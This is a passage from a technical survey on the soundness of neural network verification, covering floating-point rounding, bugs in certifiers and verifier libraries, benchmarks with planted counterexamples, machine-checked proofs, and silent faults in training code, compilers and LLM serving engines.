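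Murray counts ERAN as sound for floating-point execution, but Szász and colleagues found that its DeepPoly analysis could miss outputs when the deployed network used a different precision or order of operations from the analysis. An engineer who uses ERAN should therefore make sure both match.

### Verifying the network's C code

Another approach is to verify the program itself. Tools can convert a small network into plain C, which specifies the number format and the order of every operation. An engineer then adds an assumption about the inputs and an error state that the program must never reach. Software verifiers, which already find faults in device drivers and other C programs, can try to prove that no input satisfying the assumption leads to the error state.

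*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested eight such verifiers on 912 programs with known answers, a collection called NeuroCodeBench 2.0. The programs range from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each verifier had 900 seconds of processor time per program. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%. These are the results for five of them:

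| Tool | Correct | False alarms | False proofs | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |

On average, the tools solved 42% of the single-layer programs but only 3% of those with control networks from VNN-COMP. Mathematical functions such as the exponential add further difficulty because the C standard leaves their exact rounding to each library. Giving the verifiers one such library's code eliminated almost all of CBMC's and Pinaka's wrong verdicts on programs that call these functions, but lowered ESBMC's score.

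The problem is much harder in floating-point than in real arithmetic, as one group of 108 programs shows. They contain small networks built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so in real arithmetic a single multiplication limits how far the output can rise. ESBMC solved only 16 of the 108 programs. For layers wider than four neurons, it found some counterexamples but no proofs.

Progress has also been uneven. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 of the 912 programs but got ten wrong, while the 2026 version made no errors and solved only 114.

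The same project gives some evidence about how often rounding matters. The researchers translated 208 VNN-COMP problems with known counterexamples into C, then ran the counterexamples on the translated networks. The property still failed in 206 of the problems.

### Exact encodings and fixed-point numbers

A verifier could instead encode every rounding step as a logical constraint. Jia and Rinard point out that some general-purpose solvers can represent floating-point arithmetic exactly, but network verifiers built on such solvers used approximations because exact encodings were too slow. A more recent tool, FMIPVerify, accounts for rounding with mixed-integer programming. Murray notes that its tests used images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels and networks about a tenth the size of his own.

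Fixed-point arithmetic stores each number as a whole number of equal steps, for example steps of 1/256, so a sum is the same in any order as long as the total fits in the available bits. Products still need rounding, but the error is at most a known fraction of a step. Szász and colleagues therefore regard fixed-point arithmetic as a possible route to practically sound verification, and Jia and Rinard recommend networks with low-precision integer weights and activations for a similar reason.

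The engineer has to convert the network to this format and deploy the converted version. Its outputs will differ from the original's, so any certificate has to apply to the converted network. A proof that the two networks are equivalent may help, but it must also account for rounding in both.

### Fixing the order of operations

Fixing the order of operations makes the deployed network a single function again, which is one of the conditions that Szász and colleagues set for sound interval bounds. For language models, the main obstacle to fixing the order has been speed, because the usual deterministic modes always use the same GPU program for a given operation, even when a faster one would suit the current batch.

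In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that many of the fast programs already give the same result for any batch, as long as the server doesn't switch between them. Their system holds constant the few settings that would otherwise change with the batch. On two language models, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard set-up, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model whose developers wrote fixed-order programs for training and use, and reports little loss of speed.

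Other systems don't change the GPU programs. The system in *LLM-42* (2026) generates text by the fast method, checks it against a fixed-order calculation, and goes back if the two disagree. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the batch shape constant for requests that need repeatable results. The paper also mentions Vosti, a project that has formally verified an implementation of deterministic inference.

Fixing the order of operations does not bring the outputs closer to those of the real-number network. A program that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right in single precision will always return 0, although the exact answer is 1. An engineer still needs a bound on the rounding error, or a verifier that follows the chosen order.

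When the order of operations can't be fixed, a user can accept small differences instead. In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) designed a way for customers to check that a cloud provider ran the agreed model. They measured how much each operation's results varied across four types of GPU and set tolerances from those measurements. For transformers, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the worst-case rounding bounds. Customers can use such tolerances to detect that a provider has substituted a cheaper model, but the tolerances come from a sample of inputs, so they can't replace a worst-case bound in a certificate.

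### How VNN-COMP judges borderline counterexamples

Rounding also makes it harder for the organisers of VNN-COMP to judge cases where one tool proves a property and another returns a counterexample. Earlier competitions allowed counterexamples to violate the constraints by a small amount. A property could then hold under the exact constraints but fail under the relaxed ones, so the proof and the counterexample could both count as correct.

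Ladner and colleagues describe the new rule for 2026. The organisers ignore the output that a tool reports and run the network themselves on the tool's input, using a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes network files. The input must satisfy the specification exactly. The output then determines the result:

| Output in ONNX Runtime | Points for the counterexample | Can it refute another tool's proof? |
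|---|---|---|
| Violates the property exactly | 10 | Yes, at a cost of 150 points to the other tool |
| Violates it only if the limits move by up to 10⁻⁴ | 10 | No |
| Does not violate it even then | −150 | No |

Suppose the property is that class 1 always has the higher score. A tool that returns an input on which class 1 leads by 0.00003 gets its points, but a rival tool that proved the property isn't penalized. If class 2 leads by 0.00003 instead, the rival's proof counts as false.

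The fixed version makes the decisions repeatable, but ONNX Runtime also rounds its results. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the limit could get a different verdict on another system. A tool could therefore lose 150 points for a proof that is correct for the real-number network if the violation exists only in the rounded output.

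## Errors in the verifier itself

Rounding can make a certificate false even when the verifier does what its authors intended. The verifier can also have implementation faults. A fault that makes its bounds too loose reduces the number of certificates it issues, so someone will probably investigate, but a fault that makes them too tight increases that number, which looks like an improvement.

### Three errors in one certifier

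Leino and colleagues published code for their margin check, including the extra "not certified" class. Tobler and colleagues found three errors in this code that could make it certify inputs that aren't robust.

The first error is in the computation of layer norms. When power iteration rescales its vector, the code adds 10⁻⁹ to the vector's length before dividing by it, to avoid dividing by zero. This is harmless for lengths near 1, but not for very short vectors. If a layer's only weight is 10⁻⁵, one step shrinks the vector to length 10⁻¹⁰, and dividing by 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ gives a length of only 0.09 instead of 1. The code then reports a norm of 9.43 × 10⁻⁶, about 6% too low. For smaller weights, the error can be much larger.

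Tobler and colleagues measured the effect on a handwritten-digit network with very small weights in one layer. They had trained it for accuracy (98.45%), not robustness. The code reported a verified robust accuracy of 98.42% at Euclidean radius 1.58, yet they found counterexamples for 8,682 of the certified images in the 10,000-image test set, so at most 13% of the test images can be robust at that radius. The reported figure was already suspicious, because Leino and colleagues had reached only 63% at the same radius with a network trained to be robust.

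The second error occurs when classes tie for the top score. The "not certified" score should be the largest value of y_i + K_i r over all classes except the predicted one, but the code left out every class with the top score. At (−1, 0), the example network's scores are (0, 0) and the tie rule picks class 1. For radius 1, the "not certified" score should be 0 + 2 × 1 = 2, so the network should return "not certified". The faulty code leaves out both classes, which makes the "not certified" score minus infinity and certifies class 1 at every radius, even though the input (−0.5, −0.6), 0.78 away, is class 2.

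The third error comes from rounding. For a network with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, near the bottom of the float32 range, the code computed Lipschitz constants of 0. A constant of 0 would mean that the margin never changes, so the code certified every output at every radius.

The mathematics of the margin check was correct in all three cases. Tobler and colleagues reported the first two errors to the developers as bugs and still consider the code good enough for training. They recommend certifying outputs in safety-critical systems with a certifier that has itself been proved correct.

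### A certifier proved correct in Dafny

One neural network verifier is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in program verifier. For each procedure, the programmer states what it requires of its inputs and what it guarantees about its result. Dafny then tries to prove that the code always meets the guarantee, and the programmer adds hints where the automatic proof gets stuck.

The main guarantee is short. If the certifier accepts a score vector y at radius r, then for every input x on which the network outputs y, every input within r of x gets the same class. The proof covers each calculation behind that answer:

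- **Norms.** The program uses Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It cuts matrix entries to 16 decimal places to keep them manageable, and adds a bound on the resulting error.
- **Square roots.** It uses Heron's method, which repeatedly averages a guess g with x/g. For the square root of 2, the guesses are 2, 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.414216. They never fall below the true value.
- **The margin check.** The program refuses a certificate if Kr is at least as large as the margin. In a tie the margin is 0, so it refuses even at radius 0.

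All of this runs in exact fractions. On the network with tiny weights, the program computes a constant of 7.3 × 10⁻¹², more than 10²⁶ times the true one, because the square-root routine stops once its guesses change by less than 10⁻¹¹. This error is safe, since a constant that is too large can only make the program lose certificates.

Tobler and colleagues assumed three facts without proving them in Dafny. The first is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. The second is that the operator norm of WᵀW is the square of the operator norm of W, and the third is that a matrix's Frobenius norm is at least as large as its operator norm. These are textbook theorems, so the main risk is copying them wrongly. Dafny would accept a misstated assumption and could then prove a false guarantee from it.

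The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. Adding biases would be easy, but convolutions and other activation functions would take more work. The guarantee also does not cover rounding errors in the network's own arithmetic. Murray altered three networks to magnify these errors and refuted 24, 204 and 370 of the certifier's certificates for ordinary test images.

The proof cost very few certificates. The table compares the Dafny program with the code of Leino and colleagues on the same networks:

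| Data set | Radius | Certified by Dafny program | Certified by unverified code | Verified robust accuracy (Dafny) | Time to compute bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.76% | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 83.70% | 79.54% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 46.42% | 35.95% | 19 hours |

On MNIST, attacks showed that at most 97.46% of the test images could be robust, so the certifier missed at most 1.72% of them. Once the bounds are ready, each certificate takes about 8 milliseconds.

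The CIFAR-10 result is far below the 78.1% that the best unverified models reach at the same radius. The Dafny proof accounts for little of that gap, since the unverified code gets only 0.22 points more on the same network. Most of the gap comes from the network, whose ordinary accuracy of 57.7% is an upper limit on its verified robust accuracy. The stronger models have more advanced architectures, which the Dafny program doesn't support.

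### Scoring false proofs when nobody knows the answer

Large verifiers such as α,β-CROWN have no such proof, so their users depend on testing. Testers face the oracle problem again, because nobody knows whether the property holds on a hard instance.

VNN-COMP deals with this by comparing tools. A tool earns the usual 10 points for a false proof unless some tool finds a counterexample, in which case it loses 150 points. The penalty was the same in 2025 and 2026, and Kaulen and colleagues note that the organisers had raised it since 2022.

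If the chance that some tool finds a counterexample is q, a false proof earns on average

10(1 − q) − 150q = 10 − 160q points.

This is positive whenever q is below 1/16. The penalty is therefore a weak deterrent on benchmarks where counterexamples are very hard to find.

In 2023, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a vision transformer benchmark, and no tool had a counterexample. These proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. This precedent makes ACT's proofs for all 200 transformer instances in 2026 hard to judge. Ladner and colleagues describe a safeguard in ACT, which runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values inside it stay within the computed bounds. Suppose a faulty verifier computed a range of [−3, 0] for the example network's second hidden sum, with x₁ in [0, 2] and x₂ in [1, 3]. The input (2, 1) gives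 a sum of 1, which is outside that range and exposes the fault even though the robustness property is true. Samples can still miss a bound that is only slightly too tight.

### Planting counterexamples

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built test cases with known answers. Verifiers usually run an attack before attempting a proof, so an easy counterexample would end the test too early. The counterexamples had to be real but hidden from attacks:

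1. Choose a random input and class, and plant a counterexample near the edge of the L∞ ball around the input.
2. Train a network to misclassify the planted point by a small margin, while classifying correctly the other points that an attack tries in the ball.
3. Attack the finished network much harder, with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each and a second set of attacks. Discard the instance if any attack succeeds.

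The two training goals conflict, since correcting the network at one point tends to break it at another. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained on up to 300 recent attack points for each input. When they used only the latest point, no counterexample stayed hidden.

The benchmark has 26 small networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. It also has 260 ordinary instances, so that a developer can't simply assume that every property is false. Any proof for one of the 206 is wrong. With 100 seconds per instance, the verifiers gave these results:

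| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 10 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT | 10 | Average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Tanh, vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | None, but it doesn't support the transformers |
| PyRAT | 0 | None, but it doesn't support the transformers |

The first two figures are for splitting on neurons. When the tools split the input set instead, they gave 7 and 4 false proofs.

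α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which had an error in how it handled average pooling. Average pooling slides a window over an image and replaces the pixels in it with their average. The stride is how far the window moves each time. For a row of five pixels and a window of three, a stride of 1 gives three averages and a stride of 3 gives one. auto_LiRPA treated the stride as equal to the window size even when it wasn't, and gave no warning. Its developers have since fixed this. Marabou's developers suspected that the error in their verifier came from its link to an external solver, but nobody has established the cause.

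α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT took the first two places in the 2025 competition, and a user might have taken their agreement as strong evidence. On these networks it was worth very little, because both tools got their bounds from the same faulty library. The 2025 competition adopted SoundnessBench as one of its benchmarks.

Passing SoundnessBench is also only limited evidence that a verifier is sound. Zhou and colleagues planted faults in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to see how large the faults had to be before the benchmark detected them. On four networks, they had to shrink the bounds by 26% to 50%, or drop 38% to 45% of the new branches at each step of the search, before either tool gave a false proof. A verifier that skipped a third of its new branches would therefore have passed on these networks. A tool can also pass because it proves very little. PyRAT, for example, proved none of the ordinary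 average-pooling instances.

### Proofs that another program can check

Users can check a counterexample by running the network on it. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) gave them a way to check Marabou's proofs as well. The verifier records the steps of each proof, and a simpler program, the proof checker, checks them.

The example network with x₁ in [0, 2] and x₂ in [1, 3] shows what such a record contains. Only the second ReLU is unstable on this box, so the verifier splits on it and looks for an input with a margin of 0 or less:

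- If the second ReLU is off, the margin is x₁ + x₂, so a counterexample needs x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. Adding x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 1 gives x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, a contradiction.
- If it is on, the margin is 2x₂, so a counterexample needs 2x₂ ≤ 0. Doubling x₂ ≥ 1 gives 2x₂ ≥ 2, again a contradiction.

The record lists the two branches and the multipliers (1 and 1 in the first, 2 in the second). By the Farkas lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of such inequalities has no solution. The verifier has to search for these multipliers, but the checker only multiplies and adds. Because it needs no division, rounding is less of a problem. The checker also confirms that the branches cover every case and that each intermediate step follows an allowed rule. If rounding has led the verifier to a false proof, the check fails at that branch and the user gets a warning.

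The guarantee now depends on the checker being correct rather than the verifier, and Cordeiro and colleagues point out that Marabou's original checker is part of Marabou itself. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) moved the checker to Imandra, a programming language with its own theorem prover, and replaced floating-point numbers with exact ones. The new checker was slower than the original C++ version, and the proof of its correctness was still unfinished. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes the resulting checker as the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

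Proof records can be very large, partly because the verifier saves many intermediate results that the final proof never uses. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes them. Its best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, while adding 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) avoids some of the work by verifying a simplified network first. It attempts a proof only after a verifier finds that the property holds for the simplified network, so any verifier can do the initial search. The final record must also include a proof that the result for the simplified network carries over to the original.

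These methods work only with particular verifiers, and a checker doesn't catch every fault. Suppose a verifier uses the wrong stride for a pooling layer when it translates the network into equations. If the checker receives the same equations, it will accept a valid proof about the wrong network.

### Which parts a user still has to trust

Machine-checked proofs of certifiers differ in which parts of the system they cover. Murray proved his theory of rounding in Rocq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof, but his certifier is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines that nobody has proved correct.

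| System | What the machine-checked proof covers | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Leino and colleagues | Nothing | The whole program |
| Tobler and colleagues | The certifier's code, for a network computed in real numbers | Three assumed facts, Dafny and its compiler, and the network's own rounding |
| Murray | The theory, including the network's rounding | Assumed facts about matrix norms, Rocq, the Python code, and that the hardware rounds as assumed |
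| Marabou with a certified checker | That the checker accepts only valid proofs | The translation of the network and property into equations |

Murray's proof would not have prevented the first two errors in the code of Leino and colleagues, which arose when programmers turned correct mathematics into code. To test for such errors, he compared his program, in real-number mode, with the Dafny certifier, and the outputs matched exactly on all three of the certifier's image networks. This is good evidence for ordinary inputs, but test images rarely produce exact ties, so the comparison could miss a fault like the second one. He had no verified program to compare with the parts that handle rounding, so he relied on careful auditing and on known false certificates, all of which his program rejected. Generating the program from the Rocq definitions would close the gap between the proof and the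 program, but he leaves that to future work.

### Machine-checked proofs written with AI

Few verifiers have been proved correct because such proofs have taken so much work. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) cites CompCert, a C compiler whose correctness proofs are eight times as long as the compiler. Tobler and colleagues estimate that verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it.

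AI is rapidly reducing the effort this takes. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's AI model, Claude, took 11 days to write a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, with 13 million lines in the proof language Lean. The three facts that Tobler and colleagues assumed are trivial by comparison, so there is now little reason to leave such facts unproved.

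Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes applying the same ability to existing software. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines. No person could read that much, but nobody needs to, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that it therefore doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense, since the model has to try again.

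People still need to read what the proofs establish. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that for 239 entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, the programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Such proofs are valuable for security, but they would not have helped with Leino and colleagues' certifier, which ran normally and returned wrong answers.

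Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes writing the specification and choosing the assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying this, but Murray's experience supports their claim. He developed his Rocq proofs with Claude Code and ChatGPT. Rocq can check that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem is the one he meant. He audited the definitions, assumptions and main theorem statements himself.

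In April 2025, *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* called the direct verification of a mature neural network verifier close to infeasible. That may no longer be true. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the same project, says that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code conforms to its published standard. Such a proof is much closer to what a verifier needs than a proof that the code never crashes. But zlib already had a written standard, whereas for a tool like α,β-CROWN, someone would first have to specify what every supported layer computes. If that specification assumed that the stride of a pooling layer always equals its window size, Claude could prove the faulty version of auto_LiRPA correct.

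## Which implementation faults the checks find and miss

Even a correct verifier can miss a fault in the network's software. Most verifiers read a file of weights, so it matters whether the fault occurs before or after the file is saved.

Faults in data loading, training code or export can change the saved weights. The verifier checks the function those weights define, so it reports a problem only if that function violates the specification. Faults in input handling, compilers, numerical routines or hardware usually occur after the weights are saved and don't change the weight file. The certificate is then correct for the file, but the deployed network computes a different function. A relation test runs the deployed network, so it can catch either kind of fault if the fault breaks the relation.

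### Two faults in the example network

Suppose the export script mistakenly adds a bias of 0.5 to the first hidden neuron of the example network. The correct network has no biases, so doubling an input should double the scores. With the fault, the first score is 3.5 for (1, 2) and 6.5 for (2, 4), rather than the 7 that doubling requires, so one test catches the fault. The test works only if the source input turns the first neuron on. The pair (−1, −2) and (−2, −4) passes because the neuron stays off in both runs.

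The sensitivity bounds don't change, because a bias cancels when we subtract one output from another. The margin at (1, 2) rises from 3 to 3.5, so the margin check certifies a larger radius, 1.75 instead of 1.5. This certificate is true of the faulty network, but that network assigns (1, −0.1) to class 1, with scores of 1.4 and 1.1, while the correct network assigns it to class 2.

Because the bias is in the file, a verifier could also find it by trying to prove the doubling rule for every input. If the running program added the bias instead, the proof would succeed because the file would contain no bias, but the test would still fail.

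Now suppose the weights are right but the input code reads the two numbers in swapped order. The program then computes

(max(0, x₁ + x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁)).

The input (2, −1) should score (1, 3), which is class 2, but it now scores (1, 0), which is class 1. Swapping a vector's entries doesn't change its length, so every norm stays the same. The doubling rule also holds for every input.

A rule that treats the two inputs differently has a better chance. In the correct network, raising x₂ can never lower the first score minus the second. Here is what happens to that difference on two pairs:

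| Change of input | Correct program | Faulty program | Fault exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) to (−1, 2) | 0 to 1 | −1 to −2 | Yes |
| (1, 2) to (1, 3) | 3 to 4 | 2 to 2 | No |

No pair with a positive x₁ exposes the fault. The faulty program's second score rises only once x₂ exceeds x₁, and from that point the first score rises just as fast. If the inputs were pixel values, which can't be negative, a tester would never find a violation of this relation. Flipping the sign of x₂, which should swap the scores, does expose the fault on (1, 2), but this test also needs a negative input.

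With nonnegative inputs, it's easier to store an input with its correct scores. The input (2, 1) should give (3, 1), but the faulty program gives (3, 0). A verifier can correctly prove the rule about raising x₂ for every pair, but it misses this fault because the proof applies to the file and the fault is in the input code.

If the program had also swapped the inputs during training, the network would have learned from swapped data and the swap would not have harmed its predictions. The harm comes from a mismatch between training and use. Dwarakanath and colleagues caught 71% of planted faults with a set of relations. One of these reorders the colour channels in both training and test images, so it can't reveal that kind of mismatch.

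### Data loading and training code

The loss usually falls even when the training code is wrong, because a network fits whatever data and updates it receives. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied 88 training errors that triggered no warning. User code and training frameworks each caused 32% of them, mathematical operations and hardware 12% each, and compilers 8%.

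One of these errors affected BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model trained on 384 GPUs. Every GPU held a full copy of some small layers, and these copies should have stayed identical. A fault limited the size of updates on only the first GPU, so the copies diverged. Loss and accuracy looked normal, and the developers took 10 days to notice.

A sensitivity bound on the finished weights would not have helped, since the merged copies define a network like any other. A relation inside the training run does help: copies of the same weight must be equal. Jiang and colleagues built a tool, TrainCheck, that infers rules like this from training programs known to work and then checks them in other programs. They tested it on 20 real errors:

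| Method | Errors caught, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| TrainCheck | 18 |
| Monitoring loss, accuracy and gradient norms | 2 |
| Checking the shapes of arrays | 1 |

TrainCheck caught 18 faults, each within one training iteration of taking effect. Its false-alarm rate on working programs was below 2% when it inferred rules from five or six similar programs. It missed a fault that stopped a run early by miscounting a total, and another that corrupted the saved checkpoint. The second miss matters for verification because a verifier's weight file comes from a saved checkpoint.

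TrainCheck's rules are only as good as the programs they come from. The alternative is to compare each part of the training with an independent reference. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, describe a system of this kind that Amazon uses for language models. In September and October 2026 it found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models, and 32 of them were silent:

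| Where the problem arose | Problems | Silent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training text | 12 | 11 | Training skipped the token that ends a reply |
| Splitting or optimising a layer's computation | 14 | 6 | Some gradients were eight times too large |
| Particular text lengths | 9 | 1 | The run ran out of memory on long texts |
| Updating the weights | 7 | 4 | Most small updates had no effect |
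| Resuming from a checkpoint | 5 | 5 | The optimizer lost count of its steps |
| Converting the weights | 10 | 5 | 32 matrices loaded transposed |
| Starting a job on several machines | 4 | 0 | The job hung without an error message |

The lost updates came from rounding. The program stored its weights in bfloat16, in which a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012. With a learning rate of 0.000005, a typical update is far smaller than half a step, so rounding leaves the weight unchanged. In the sample the team checked, 92% of the weights that should have changed kept their old value.

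Watching whole training runs was a poor way to find silent problems. It was the first method to reveal 21 of the 61 problems, but only one of those was silent. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that had passed.

Comparing results with a reference requires a tolerance, which is hard to choose. Wen and colleagues compare the gradients from one training step with those from a separate, high-precision calculation, and allow a difference of up to four times the measured noise. In the runs they examined, the difference reached 3.44 times the noise in steps with no known fault and started at 4.35 times in faulty steps that failed the check. The gap is narrow, and a somewhat milder fault would pass. *TTrace* (2025) instead derives its thresholds from a mathematical bound on rounding error.

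*TrainVerify* (2025) replaces the comparison with a proof that a plan for splitting training over many devices is mathematically equivalent to the original model. The proof removes an important source of faults, but if the description of the original model is wrong, the plan will match that wrong description.

### Export, loading and input handling

The transposed matrices in the table belonged to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The matrices are square, so transposing them kept their shape, and no shape check could catch the error. A sensitivity bound based on operator norms couldn't either, because transposing a matrix never changes its operator norm. For example, [[1, 2], [0, 1]] and its transpose both have norm 2.41, but the original sends (0, 1) to (2, 1), while the transpose leaves it unchanged.

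The training loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48. It then fell, and the run passed the checks for stable training because they didn't cover the starting value. The team found the fault by reading the conversion code and confirmed it with the gradient comparison.

Two simple tests from the same system are worth copying. Before loading a model, the test program fills every weight with NaN ("not a number"), so any weight the loader skips stays NaN and is easy to detect. To test the export, it trains for one step with a learning rate of zero. The exported weights must then match the originals bit for bit, so no one has to choose a tolerance.

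Even a correctly exported ONNX file doesn't contain enough implementation detail to verify the program that will run, as *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* points out.

Input handling can also change what a certificate means without changing the weights. Suppose a verifier certifies an L∞ radius of 0.1 for a network that expects pixel values from 0 to 1. An engineer will read this as about 25 of the 255 grey levels. If the input code omits the division by 255, the same 0.1 covers only a tenth of one grey level. The original certificate also applied to an image scaled differently from the one the network now receives. Checking the example network's predicted classes wouldn't reveal this fault, because multiplying every input by 255 multiplies both scores by 255 and leaves their order the same.

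### Compilers and numerical libraries

Before deployment, a compiler often rewrites a network into a faster program that calls specialised routines (kernels) for operations such as matrix multiplication. Developers usually look for faults in this program by differential testing, in which they run the same network on two implementations and compare the outputs, so they don't need to know the correct output in advance.

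In *CRADLE*, Pham, Lutellier and colleagues (2019) ran 30 trained models on three numerical libraries and found 12 faults. One was in batch normalisation, which subtracts a mean from each value and divides by a measure of spread. The correct divisor is √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant, but one library used √variance + ε. If the variance is 1 and ε is 0.001, the two differ by only 0.05%. If the variance is 0.0001, the correct divisor is 0.033 and the faulty one is 0.011, so the layer amplifies changes three times as much as it should. A Lipschitz constant computed from the model file with the correct divisor would be too small for the deployed network, and a certificate based on it could be false.

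Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this fault. A dog-breed classifier ranked the right breed first on 29.9% of images with either library, although the libraries disagreed on individual images. Another model gave inconsistent results on 580 of 5,000 images. Pham and colleagues therefore compare the outputs image by image.

Existing models use only a small part of what a compiler can do. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *NNSmith*, generated random, valid networks, compiled them and compared the results with a reference. They found 72 new faults, of which 55 caused crashes or error messages and 17 gave wrong results. Ten were in PyTorch's export to ONNX, and 12 were in ONNX Runtime, the program that now decides disputed counterexamples in VNN-COMP. One faulty compiler rule cancelled a division against a multiplication even though the division rounded down. With rounding, dividing 5 by 2 and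 then multiplying by 2 gives 4, not 5.

This approach misses many faults. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, collected 116 faults that made compiled models return wrong outputs without reporting an error. They ran five testing tools on 77 of them. Together the tools found 26, and NNSmith found four. The tools found none of the 15 faults in how the compiler captures a model's structure. Some of these appear only when the compiled model is run repeatedly with different inputs, but the tools ran it only once. Li and colleagues then used a language model to modify existing tests to resemble past faults, and found 23 new faults, all of which PyTorch's developers confirmed.

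Differential testing also misses faults that both implementations share. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, used old bug reports to write tests for similar functions, each with its own rule for a correct result. They found 79 new faults in three libraries, including 31 silent ones in PyTorch. Comparing CPU and GPU results would have missed 96% of the silent ones, and 74% had been there for more than three years.

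Even a large difference can be hard to interpret. *Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning* (2026) reports 26 faults in PyTorch and TensorFlow, of which developers had confirmed 18. The developers rejected another report, in which the CPU and GPU results differed by about a billion, as ordinary rounding. The paper does not count this report as a false alarm, but a difference of a billion could be tiny relative to the numbers involved.

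### Faults in a running service

Language models usually run on serving engines, programs that handle many requests at once. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 929 faults from five of these engines. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied silent errors in two of the most widely used, vLLM and SGLang. One error cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 model on a standard test by almost 30%. The engine had misused a setting that limits how far back the model looks in a text, and developers spent months pursuing wrong explanations.

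About 19% of the errors came purely from limited numerical precision, so a tester has to separate rounding from logical faults. Ekka does this by comparing the engine's internal values with those of a reference program in both low and full precision:

error ratio = (distance from engine to full-precision reference) / (distance from low-precision reference to full-precision reference).

A ratio near 1 means the engine's error is about what rounding would cause. Ekka looks for the earliest component where the ratio rises and stays high. On a set of known errors, it identified the cause on the first attempt 80% of the time. It also found four new errors.

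Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes faults that made the company's Claude models worse for several weeks:

- **Routing.** The system sent some short requests to servers set up for very long texts. This affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how the system spread its load.
- **Corrupted output.** A wrong setting sometimes gave high probabilities to unsuitable tokens, such as Thai characters in an English answer.
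- **Compilation.** A compiler fault affected a fast, approximate search for the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it sometimes returned completely wrong results.

A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden the compiler fault. Engineers removed the workaround in August 2025 because they thought they had fixed the original problem, a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit calculations. The fault also appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations and on whether debugging tools were running.

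None of these faults changed the model's weights, so no analysis of the weight file could have found them. Anthropic's evaluations also missed them. The company says it relied too much on noisy evaluations, and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, which hides the fault from a test that scores only the final answer. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

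Noise makes small faults hard to detect with a benchmark. If a fault lowers the score from 80% to 79.6%, a tester would need about 80,000 independent questions for each version to make the drop twice as large as its standard error. More questions still won't help if the benchmark bypasses the production router.

More specific checks need far less data. For example, the candidates that the search returns must always include the most probable token, so a single violation proves a fault without anyone judging answer quality. The faulty search gave correct results on ordinary processors, so comparing against those results could also have exposed the fault, but only at an affected batch size. Anthropic has since switched to an exact search, added tests for unexpected characters, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

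### Weights that change after verification

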